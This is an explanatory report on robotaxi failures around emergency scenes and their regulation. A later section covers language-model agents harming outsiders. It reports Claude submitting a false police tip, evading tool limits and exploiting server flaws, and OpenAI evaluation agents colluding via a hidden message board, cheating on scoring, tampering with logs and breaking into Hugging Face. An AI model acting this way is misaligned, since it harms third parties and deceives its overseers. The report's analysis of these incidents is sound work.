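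An operator can also take its cars off the road before they need help. On 18 November 2026, Waymo suspended its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The following Monday, with more storms on the way, it stopped the service at 4 am and gave no date to restart (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Customers had to travel another way, but cars parked at the depot could not block the streets.

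## 2026: regulators gain powers over robotaxi fleets

In the spring of 2026, emergency officials from San Francisco and Austin told NHTSA in a private meeting that Waymo's cars had got worse at dealing with emergencies. WIRED reported part of the discussion, and Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* summarises that report. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's emergency management department, said the city was seeing "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon".

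By December, California police could report a driverless car's traffic violations, emergency workers could order robotaxis out of an area, and the state had taken Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways.

### The shooting in Austin

At 1:58 am on 1 March 2026, emergency services in Austin received the first call about a mass shooting on West Sixth Street, in which four people died, including the gunman. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. Soon afterwards, firefighters who had set up a corridor for ambulances found four or five Waymo cars backed up at a nearby junction, with ambulances queuing behind them. The Austin Chronicle took this account from city officials' testimony at a council meeting on 29 April.

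Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after someone reached Waymo's remote assistance. City officials said the first blockage, on Nueces Street, had not affected patients or the overall response.

Drivers have to follow a police officer's directions even when the traffic light shows something else. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told the council that driverless cars obeyed the lights more than the officers. When one car got stuck, the driverless cars behind it were likely to get stuck too, because they had the same policy.

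Austin also emails the companies when it expects many emergency workers at a scene, asking them to keep their cars 1,000 feet away for at least an hour, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*. On 1 March Waymo acted late and closed off a much smaller area than the city had requested. Waymo said it had since changed its rules to match or exceed the city's request.

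Austin could only ask, because Texas has banned cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017 (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The state's new rules were not due to take effect until May. Waymo sent nobody to the council meeting. It told the Chronicle that it had already answered officials' questions and given them a detailed, confidential account of the night.

### Could an update have made the cars worse?

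Software engineers call it a *regression* when a new version does worse at something the old version could do. In a fleet, a regression reaches every copy as quickly as an improvement does.

Changing only one part of a driving policy's behaviour is hard. When engineers train a model on new examples, the training adjusts numbers that the model also uses in many other situations, so its performance in a rare situation can fall even as its average performance improves. A better model can also clash with older parts of the software, as in Waymo's school bus fault.

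Suppose engineers test a new version on 10,000 recorded scenes, 20 of which include a police officer directing traffic by hand.

| Scenes handled correctly | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes (9,980) | 9,700 | 9,750 |
| Hand signals (20) | 18 | 12 |
| All scenes (10,000) | 97.2% | 97.6% |

The new version does better overall, although its success rate with hand signals has dropped from 90% to 60%. Engineers can guard against this by scoring each kind of scene separately and holding back any version that does worse on one of them. But they need many recordings of rare events, because with only 20 scenes, a drop from 18 successes to 16 could easily be chance.

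Nobody has shown publicly that an update made Waymo's cars worse at emergencies. The published remarks from the meeting include no dates, software versions or rates. Austin's public dashboard had logged 248 incidents since 2023, but the city had not verified them independently. Fleets were also growing, which can raise the total even if each car causes fewer incidents. If the number of cars doubles and each causes a quarter fewer incidents, the total rises by half.

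Some of the complaints fit other explanations better. White said police had noticed the problem with hand signals in July 2023, so Waymo may never have fixed it. The officials complained that it could take up to three minutes to reach a person at Waymo, which might be a staffing problem.

The best evidence for a regression is that two cities whose cars run the same policy both complained. A bad update would probably cause a sudden increase in incidents in both cities when it reached their cars, whereas a growing fleet would cause a gradual one. Waymo could check which happened by comparing its incident logs with its release dates.

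### NHTSA's letter to the industry

On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) sent a letter to the developers of driverless cars. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that the agency had found a "clear pattern" of cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

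The letter named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* identified Waymo as the company Morrison meant. According to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, TechCrunch had found at least six incidents up to March in which emergency workers had to take control of a Waymo car. In June, a police officer had to move a Waymo car that was blocking the way to a gas explosion at an apartment building.

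Morrison called the cars' inability to handle these scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergencies were rare "edge cases". The letter doesn't define the term, but engineers know it from the ISO 21448 standard. It means that a system's specification or performance falls short in a way that can create a hazard, even though nothing has broken. A maker therefore can't answer the complaint by showing that the car worked as designed.

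However, a functional insufficiency is not the same as a safety defect, which would require a recall. In the letter, NHTSA told companies to make the problem a priority and said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. It didn't declare a defect, set a standard for the cars to meet or specify a penalty. In *Green Lights and Red Flags*, the lawyer Fischer (2026) described the letter as a call to action and not a binding rule. Axios pointed out that NHTSA often opens investigations over similar concerns but had not opened one in this case.

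NHTSA does not appear to have published what the companies proposed at the meetings. On 30 July it announced that it would take public comments on new guidance for driverless cars, on subjects including emergency workers and remote assistance. The existing guidance dated from 2017.

The same announcement allowed Zoox, which Amazon owns, to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. These cars have no steering wheel, so a police officer can't get in and drive one away. Philip Koopman, who had warned about blackouts, and his co-author Junko wrote in *Mid-Summer News* that it remained to be seen what would happen the first time an emergency worker needed to move one. They also noted that Zoox had recalled its software because a car could drive into heavy smoke at a fire scene, so the problem was not limited to Waymo.

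In late July, Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a bill that would give NHTSA two years to write minimum standards for how driverless cars deal with emergency workers. Companies would have to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and keep their cars out of any area that officials closed, for up to 72 hours. Unlike the letter, the bill includes civil penalties. But the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* described wider legislation on driverless passenger cars as unlikely to pass Congress in that session.

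### How a notice of noncompliance works

California had already adopted similar requirements. Its law AB 1777 took effect on 1 July 2026, along with rules that the DMV had approved in April. A DMV spokesperson told the Miami Herald that one purpose was to close "the gap in how moving violations are handled".

Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the car's manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the steps:

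1. An officer sees a driverless car commit what looks like a traffic violation. If the officer stops the car, they can tell the company's remote operator that they are issuing a notice.
2. The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers, or gives it to someone the company sends to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to an address that the company has provided.
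3. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it.
4. If the officer thought the car might injure someone, they can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit if the company misses a deadline. Still, it is odd that the DMV relies on the company to forward complaints about itself when the police could send the DMV a copy. The memo also doesn't specify when a company has "received" a notice that an officer left in an empty car.

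Fox 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* reports that the law sets no financial or criminal penalty for notices, even repeated ones, and leaves the DMV to decide how they affect a permit. A permit restriction can take a whole fleet off the road, which gives companies a much stronger reason to fix a fault than fines would, provided they expect the DMV to act. Even ten fines a day at the $490 that human drivers pay for obstructing a fire engine would cost Waymo only about $4 a day per car in the Bay Area.

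Notices could also help the DMV find shared faults. A police department might treat one car's illegal turn as an isolated mistake. The DMV receives notices from the whole state, so it can check whether the same company's cars are making the same mistake in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Austin's schools had found their pattern by sorting citations in much the same way.

The DMV does not appear to have published how many notices police have issued since July. Any count would miss violations that no officer saw. An opinion article in the San Francisco Examiner argued that robotaxis should report their own major violations. The cars' recordings would make many of these easy to find, but a software fault can also hide the violation it causes. If a car enters a closed lane because its software failed to recognise the cones, the software won't record that the lane was closed, and someone would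 have to review the video to find the violation.

### Thirty seconds to answer and two minutes to leave

California also requires companies to run a 24-hour emergency hotline and to equip their cars so that officers can talk to remote staff. Staff must respond within 30 seconds. Waymo would have missed that deadline by a wide margin during the December 2025 blackout, when San Francisco's dispatchers spent most of their calls to the company on hold.

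Emergency officials can now also close an area to driverless cars by sending the companies an electronic order, which gives the cars two minutes to leave or change their route. One message can redirect a whole fleet, whereas police can't ask each human driver in a neighbourhood to go another way.

An order like this might have helped in Austin. The ambulance met the Waymo car about eight minutes after the first emergency call, so a dispatcher would have had time to close the area. Two minutes is also long enough to leave the area in light traffic, since a car at 15 miles an hour covers half a mile in that time. It may not be enough in a traffic jam, and the order won't help with a car that has lost its connection or is waiting for an assistant. If all the cars take the same way out, they could block that street too.

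Jalopnik objected that sending an order takes time that emergency workers don't have, and that a car should respond to the person standing in front of it. The first crew to arrive will often need cars to respond that way. The new powers make Waymo's cars easier to manage from a control room, but they don't improve the cars' ability to interpret hand signals.

### California takes Waymo off the freeways

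Waymo first had trouble with freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026. It paused its freeway service in May after several cars drove into closed sections (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). In June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such cases, and in late July it resumed freeway rides, starting in Phoenix.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were running a *traffic break* on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, police drive slowly ahead of the traffic in all lanes to hold it back, for example while someone removes debris. A video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car to slow it down. Potter reports both events in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

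California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The order covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. The spokesperson said this happened despite restrictions and corrective actions after similar incidents on 18 May.

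Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and that the events were "largely isolated incidents". It is hard to accept that three cars in the same closure were isolated incidents. One confusing set of cones may have misled all three, and if so, it would probably have misled the next Waymo car too. The DMV has not published a technical explanation, so the November incidents may have a different cause from those in May.

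The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo's statement didn't explain the national pause. A likely reason is that its cars run the same policy in every state, so if Waymo had kept driving on freeways in Arizona, it would have had to explain why road workers there were safer. A decision made in California gave some protection to Austin, which can't regulate the cars itself.

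Waymo continued to offer rides on ordinary streets and to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants evidence that the driverless cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It gave no timetable. As of early December, neither the DMV nor Waymo appears to have announced a return to freeways.

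The DMV acted six days after the cars entered the closure, without waiting for an injury. In 2023, it suspended Cruise only after a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. The freeway order was also narrower than that suspension, since Waymo could keep most of its service. The order doesn't show that the DMV would act as quickly against cars that block fire engines, because a car among road workers could easily kill someone directly, while the harm from a delayed fire engine is harder to prove.

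### What companies have to report

The main federal requirement is that companies report crashes. Before NHTSA introduced it in 2021, the agency learned of crashes involving automated cars from the news, police or companies that chose to tell it. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that companies must now report many of these crashes by a deadline. In June 2025 the agency stopped requiring reports of some kinds of crash that had seldom led to follow-up. In a paper, the California Assembly Transportation Committee counts 927 reports in 12 months.

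The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used these reports to show that robotaxis have fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Phil and Junko. But the reports leave out obstructions.

Since 2014, California had required companies testing self-driving cars to report each time a safety driver took over from the software because of a failure or other concern. Companies didn't have to report anything similar from their commercial services. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes the replacement that the DMV proposed in February. Companies would report notices of noncompliance, system failures, crashes, miles driven and every *immobilisation* of a driverless car, in testing or in commercial service.

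The proposal also covers hard braking, but only in testing. Braking counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more. A car carrying a paying passenger could brake just as hard in front of a cyclist without producing a report.

| Event | Federal crash report | California's reports, as proposed |
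|---|---|---|
| A car hits a cyclist | Usually | Usually |
| A car breaks down in front of a fire station | No | Yes, as an immobilisation |
| A car enters a construction zone and drives out again | No | Only if police issue a notice |
| A car ignores hand signals, then moves when the light changes | No | Only if police issue a notice |
| Forty cars reverse and beep beside a bedroom | No | No |
| Fifty empty cars turn round in a cul-de-sac | No | No |

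The mileage figures may be as valuable as the immobilisation counts, because they would help regulators tell whether immobilisations rose because the cars drove worse or because the fleet grew. San Francisco couldn't make that distinction in 2023. Suppose a company reports 300 immobilisations over 5 million miles in one month and 360 over 8 million miles in a month later that year. The count has risen by 20%, but the rate has fallen by a quarter, from 60 to 45 per million miles. Regulators could use the same calculation to test a claim that a company's cars had got worse. It would work best for common faults, because total mileage doesn't show how often the cars met rarer situations such as emergency scenes.

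Neither set of reports would have shown the noise in Santa Monica, the empty cars in Atlanta, or how many people missed a bus or lost a parking space because of a robotaxi. In the cases in the last two rows of the table, each car moves normally and breaks no traffic law, so the companies have no single event to report.

Regulators could detect such gatherings with a different kind of report, such as an hourly count of the empty cars that used each street. A dead-end street with 50 visits in the early morning would stand out. Cities would still have to measure noise separately, but high counts beside apartment buildings would help them choose where to do it. Operators must already track their cars to dispatch them, and counting only empty cars would reveal little about where passengers went.

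## 2026: language-model agents act on outsiders' systems

In the first half of 2025, screenshots of ChatGPT conversations began to appear in the error logs of Soundslice, a website that turns photographs of sheet music into music people can play and edit. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music in plain text, which Soundslice had never supported. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) recalls being mystified for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and it told him to go to Soundslice to hear his tablature played.

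New users kept arriving with false expectations, which Holovaty thought made his company look bad, but the uploads didn't strain the site's storage or bandwidth, according to BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT hallucinated about music app Soundslice*. Soundslice considered disclaimers but instead built the missing feature, which had been near the bottom of his list. He was glad to help people but felt that ChatGPT had forced him to build it.

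Soundslice was a bystander because the conversations were between OpenAI and its users. Soundslice was lucky that the evidence came as screenshots of the product responsible.

### Why copies repeat an invention

A language model writes by drawing each word from probabilities that it computes from the text so far. Two people who ask the same question may get different answers, but both answers come from the same probabilities. If one answer in 50 describes a feature that doesn't exist and 100,000 people ask, about 2,000 of them will read about it.

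The same habit is more dangerous in programming. Programmers build software from *packages*, pieces of code they download from public registries, and language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on about 40,000 programming questions and collected more than a million recommendations, according to *PackMonitor* (2026). In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% came back every time and 39% never came back.

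*PackMonitor* explains that attackers can collect the package names that models invent often and register them first. A name that a model invents only once is of little use to an attacker. The next programmer who follows the model's advice and installs a package under one of the registered names gets the attacker's code. This also exposes the people who use the finished software, who, unlike the programmer, didn't choose to use the model.

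Newer measurements vary a lot with the model. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended. Some of these models are tiny, and one invented nearly half its packages, so the average is a poor guide to the models that most people use. The average would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted Python's built-in modules, which aren't in the registry, as inventions.

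Letting the models look up information before answering cut the rate to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* proposes checking names while the model is still writing them. But a check against the registry won't help once an attacker has registered the name, because the package then exists.

### Different models make the same mistakes

Using several companies' models gives less protection than it would if the models made errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question in that test had three wrong answers, so models that picked among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In a larger test, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13%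 by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies, and the mistakes they still made were more alike.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable, since all the firms were filling the same job. But an applicant whom one model underrates can't rely on another firm's model to correct the error.

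Copies can also make a poor joint decision without any of them making a mistake. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts each had to send a job to service A, which could complete six jobs, or service B, which could complete two. They couldn't see one another's choices. If each agent picks A with probability *p*, and *X* is the number that do, the expected number of completed jobs is

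$$E(p) = \mathbb{E}[\min(X,6)] + \mathbb{E}[\min(9-X,2)]$$

Nine agents choosing between A and B complete eight jobs if they split perfectly, and 7.29 on average if each picks A with probability 0.81. When the agents saw a record of a recent success at A, all nine sometimes chose it, so they completed six jobs and left B idle. A was a sensible choice for any one agent, but the group would have done better on average if each had chosen at random with that probability. The delivery robots that all wait on the same quiet corner have the same problem, and adding some randomness to their policy would spread them out.

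*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which four copies of one model drew on an energy reserve. They conserved the reserve when energy was plentiful, but when energy was scarcest, their early requests averaged 1.21 times the most the reserve could replace, and they depleted it. Nobody else depended on the reserve, so they harmed only themselves.

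### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open cases. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in and submitted the form, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

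Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. They called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the call to the police, sorts its cases into four groups. Claude had:

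- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own page-fetching tool.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact "minimal". That is fair for the police tip, which the website's filter sent to a spam folder. Had the tip got through, a detective might have spent hours on it, as curl's volunteers did on invented security flaws.

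Anthropic did not name the organisations, because they had asked it not to and because it didn't want to expose weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check how small the impact was.

Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and is changing its training. Cutting off access protects websites from Anthropic's tests, but customers' agents need the web to do their jobs. Of the two measures, only the change in training can protect websites from those agents.

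### One bad run or a shared fault?

The false tip was one act by one copy of Claude, and nobody has published how often other copies would do the same. Measuring that rate would require running the same situation many times.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%), Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the rate could be much lower for publicly available models.

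After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found that Claude had got into outside systems in six of them. Four of the six affected the same organisation, according to the disclosure quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Anthropic says that each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents.

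Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which makes the behaviour sound very rare. But when Anthropic recreated the scenarios, the rate of severely harmful actions was 82%, and newer models brought it down only to 31–33%, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. Both results can be true. The number of harmful runs is roughly

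$$\text{harmful runs} = \text{all runs} \times \text{share that meet the trigger} \times \text{rate once triggered}$$

The trigger was rare, because it took both an outside partner telling Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and a configuration mistake that connected it. The partner had built the evaluations. The 82% figure probably overstates the risk in a typical misconfigured run, because Anthropic recreated scenarios in which something had already gone wrong. Still, a fault with a rare trigger can look harmless until the trigger becomes common. For example, Waymo's confirmation checks at dark traffic lights worked well until a third of the city lost power.

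### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known incident of this kind took place in July 2026, when agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were active there for four and a half days. Hugging Face's security alarms detected the intrusion, and its investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its logs. OpenAI had not known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

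About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), although people first assumed that one or two were responsible. The figure came from an investigation by two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

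METR's investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, whereas early accounts, including OpenAI's, said they were trying to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any task in the evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Hugging Face was involved only because the agents hoped to find something useful there.

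The agents read one another's messages, so some of the 700 (out of 1,200) that attacked an outside company may have joined attacks that others had started, when alone they would have stayed within their tasks. The 58% figure therefore shouldn't be read as each copy's chance of attacking. Nagaraj and Lee's branching ratio, the average number of other agents each attacker brings in, fits this case better than a fixed probability for each copy. If the ratio is above one, a few attackers can be enough to involve most of the fleet. Rerunning the evaluation without the message board would show how many agents attack without influence from the others.

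### The website sees requests, the developer has transcripts

Claude's tip looked to the Philadelphia police like any other web form submission. Hugging Face could see what the intruders did, but not how many hundreds there were or what their purpose was. The developer has the *transcripts*, which record each agent's instructions, written reasoning, commands and the results. Anthropic could use them to identify the model, date and task behind the tip.

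When a language-model agent visits a website, the site's operator usually has only server logs as evidence of what was done by the agent, which may identify itself no better than a crawler does. The operator therefore depends on the agent's developer to look for problems and report them.

Developers can also miss incidents when they search their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company's first search used AI agents, for speed, and overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting files for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which would take a person more than 75 working years to read at one a minute. Claude reviewed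 the flagged transcripts.

The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, though the search relied on Claude to recognise Claude's misconduct. The police learned of the false tip, a much less serious case, a month after Anthropic published these results.

Outside investigators need the developer's permission. Fortune reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. METR says that OpenAI later shared more data and that this made the work much stronger. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total and that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

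METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens more incidents at all the major AI companies. In September, Reuters reported a previously undisclosed incident in which OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website that spring.

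### When everyone has their own agent

Agents also affect people by competing for shared resources. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had groups of simulated users share a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project, a clinic's calendar or a group booking. There was never enough for everyone to get all they wanted. In some runs, one agent served the whole group. In others, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. The study covered 77 scenarios and five models, usually with 20 runs of each scenario in each arrangement.

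| Shared resource | What the score measures | One agent for everyone (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | One agent each (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Code queue | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

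In the group bookings, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. Some of these requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of medication.

The clinic scenario is the most similar to the cases with bystanders. Its calendar is full, so fitting in an urgent patient means moving someone with a routine appointment who never contacted an agent. A run counted as a success only if that person also got a new appointment.

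The scores can hide harm to individual users. In the computing test, agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher because the group finished more valuable work. Another AI model judged whether the agents had consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against people's.

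Inactivity was also a problem in larger teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

No single fix worked everywhere. Clearer instructions raised Opus 5's clinic score from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's score. In group bookings, agents often paid before reading a message with the special request. Putting one agent in charge of payment barely helped. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages made 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeed, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. A booking website could add this block itself, without waiting for anyone to retrain a model.

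### Why teams missed patients with sepsis

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied agents that work for the same customer. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The customer wanted the program to catch at least 95% of cases and to cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

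Nobody could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which gives a minimum average of

$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1445$$

dollars per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between saving the customer money and protecting the patients, who were outside the deal. (The patient records were synthetic.)

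Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team's programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did, missing 16 to 17 more patients out of 28. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But in a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on other work.

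The main explanation they propose is *diffusion of responsibility*, psychologists' term for people's failure to help in an emergency because others are present. Each programmer had one part to build. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they did notice. An agent that works only on its assigned part is following instructions, but if every agent does this, none takes responsibility for the whole program.

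The table gives the average gain over an ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught. The last column shows how much of the gain remains after adjusting for whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Change | Gain, percentage points | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| One agent responsible for safety | 26.4 | 6.4 |
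| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Specification and responsible agent | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the difference between a single agent and a team. This is good evidence for the explanation but not proof. The AI model that labelled the behaviours in the transcripts already had each run's result, which could have influenced the labels. In the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

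Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Unlike the responsible agent, the specification seems to work by making each programmer more cautious. This difference may be why the two work best together.

Both studies show that a fault can depend on how the agents are organized. The developer could retrain the model, but a customer who sets up a team can also appoint a safety lead the same day. Neither study compared a team of copies with a team of different models, so they don't show that these problems happen because the agents are identical.

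### California and the European Commission respond

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state will probably seek evidence of what OpenAI had seen its agents do before July. The lawsuit lets it demand internal records, which neither the Philadelphia police nor an ordinary website owner could obtain by asking. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

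By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission does not appear to have announced them yet.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The break-in at Hugging Face and the false tip in Philadelphia happened in July, before these powers took effect.

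Some lawyers argue that the act doesn't apply in any case, because it exempts research. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that they had meant to test their agents in simulations, but the systems the agents got into were real.

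## Who may demand a fix

The argument over the EU's research exemption is about the wording of one law, but most of the cases since 2003 also involve a broader disagreement about who may require an operator to change its policy.

### What each side claims

Robotaxi companies want one set of national rules. They argue that a single update can correct every car, that their cars crash much less often than human drivers, and that differing local rules would delay the cars and so lead to more deaths. Jeff Farrah, who heads the industry's association, said the SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill, offered "clear rules, strong safety standards, and the regulatory certainty" to expand nationwide, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026). Representative Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, called driverless cars "a tool to save lives" in Bloomberg Government's *House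 Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

The federal government also wants uniform rules. In July 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary national programme "with preemptive authority to avoid a patchwork of State laws", as Fischer reports. NHTSA has a three-year, $5 million partnership to help develop the first national performance standard for driverless cars. The administration is also working on requirements for how the cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). State regulators claim similar authority within their states, and California's DMV can already suspend or restrict a company's permit.

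Cities, school districts and residents argue that people who are harmed should have a say, but not all of them insist on local power. San Francisco's leaders support Representative Kevin Mullin's federal bill on emergency workers, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). A federal rule would serve the city's purposes as well as a local one.

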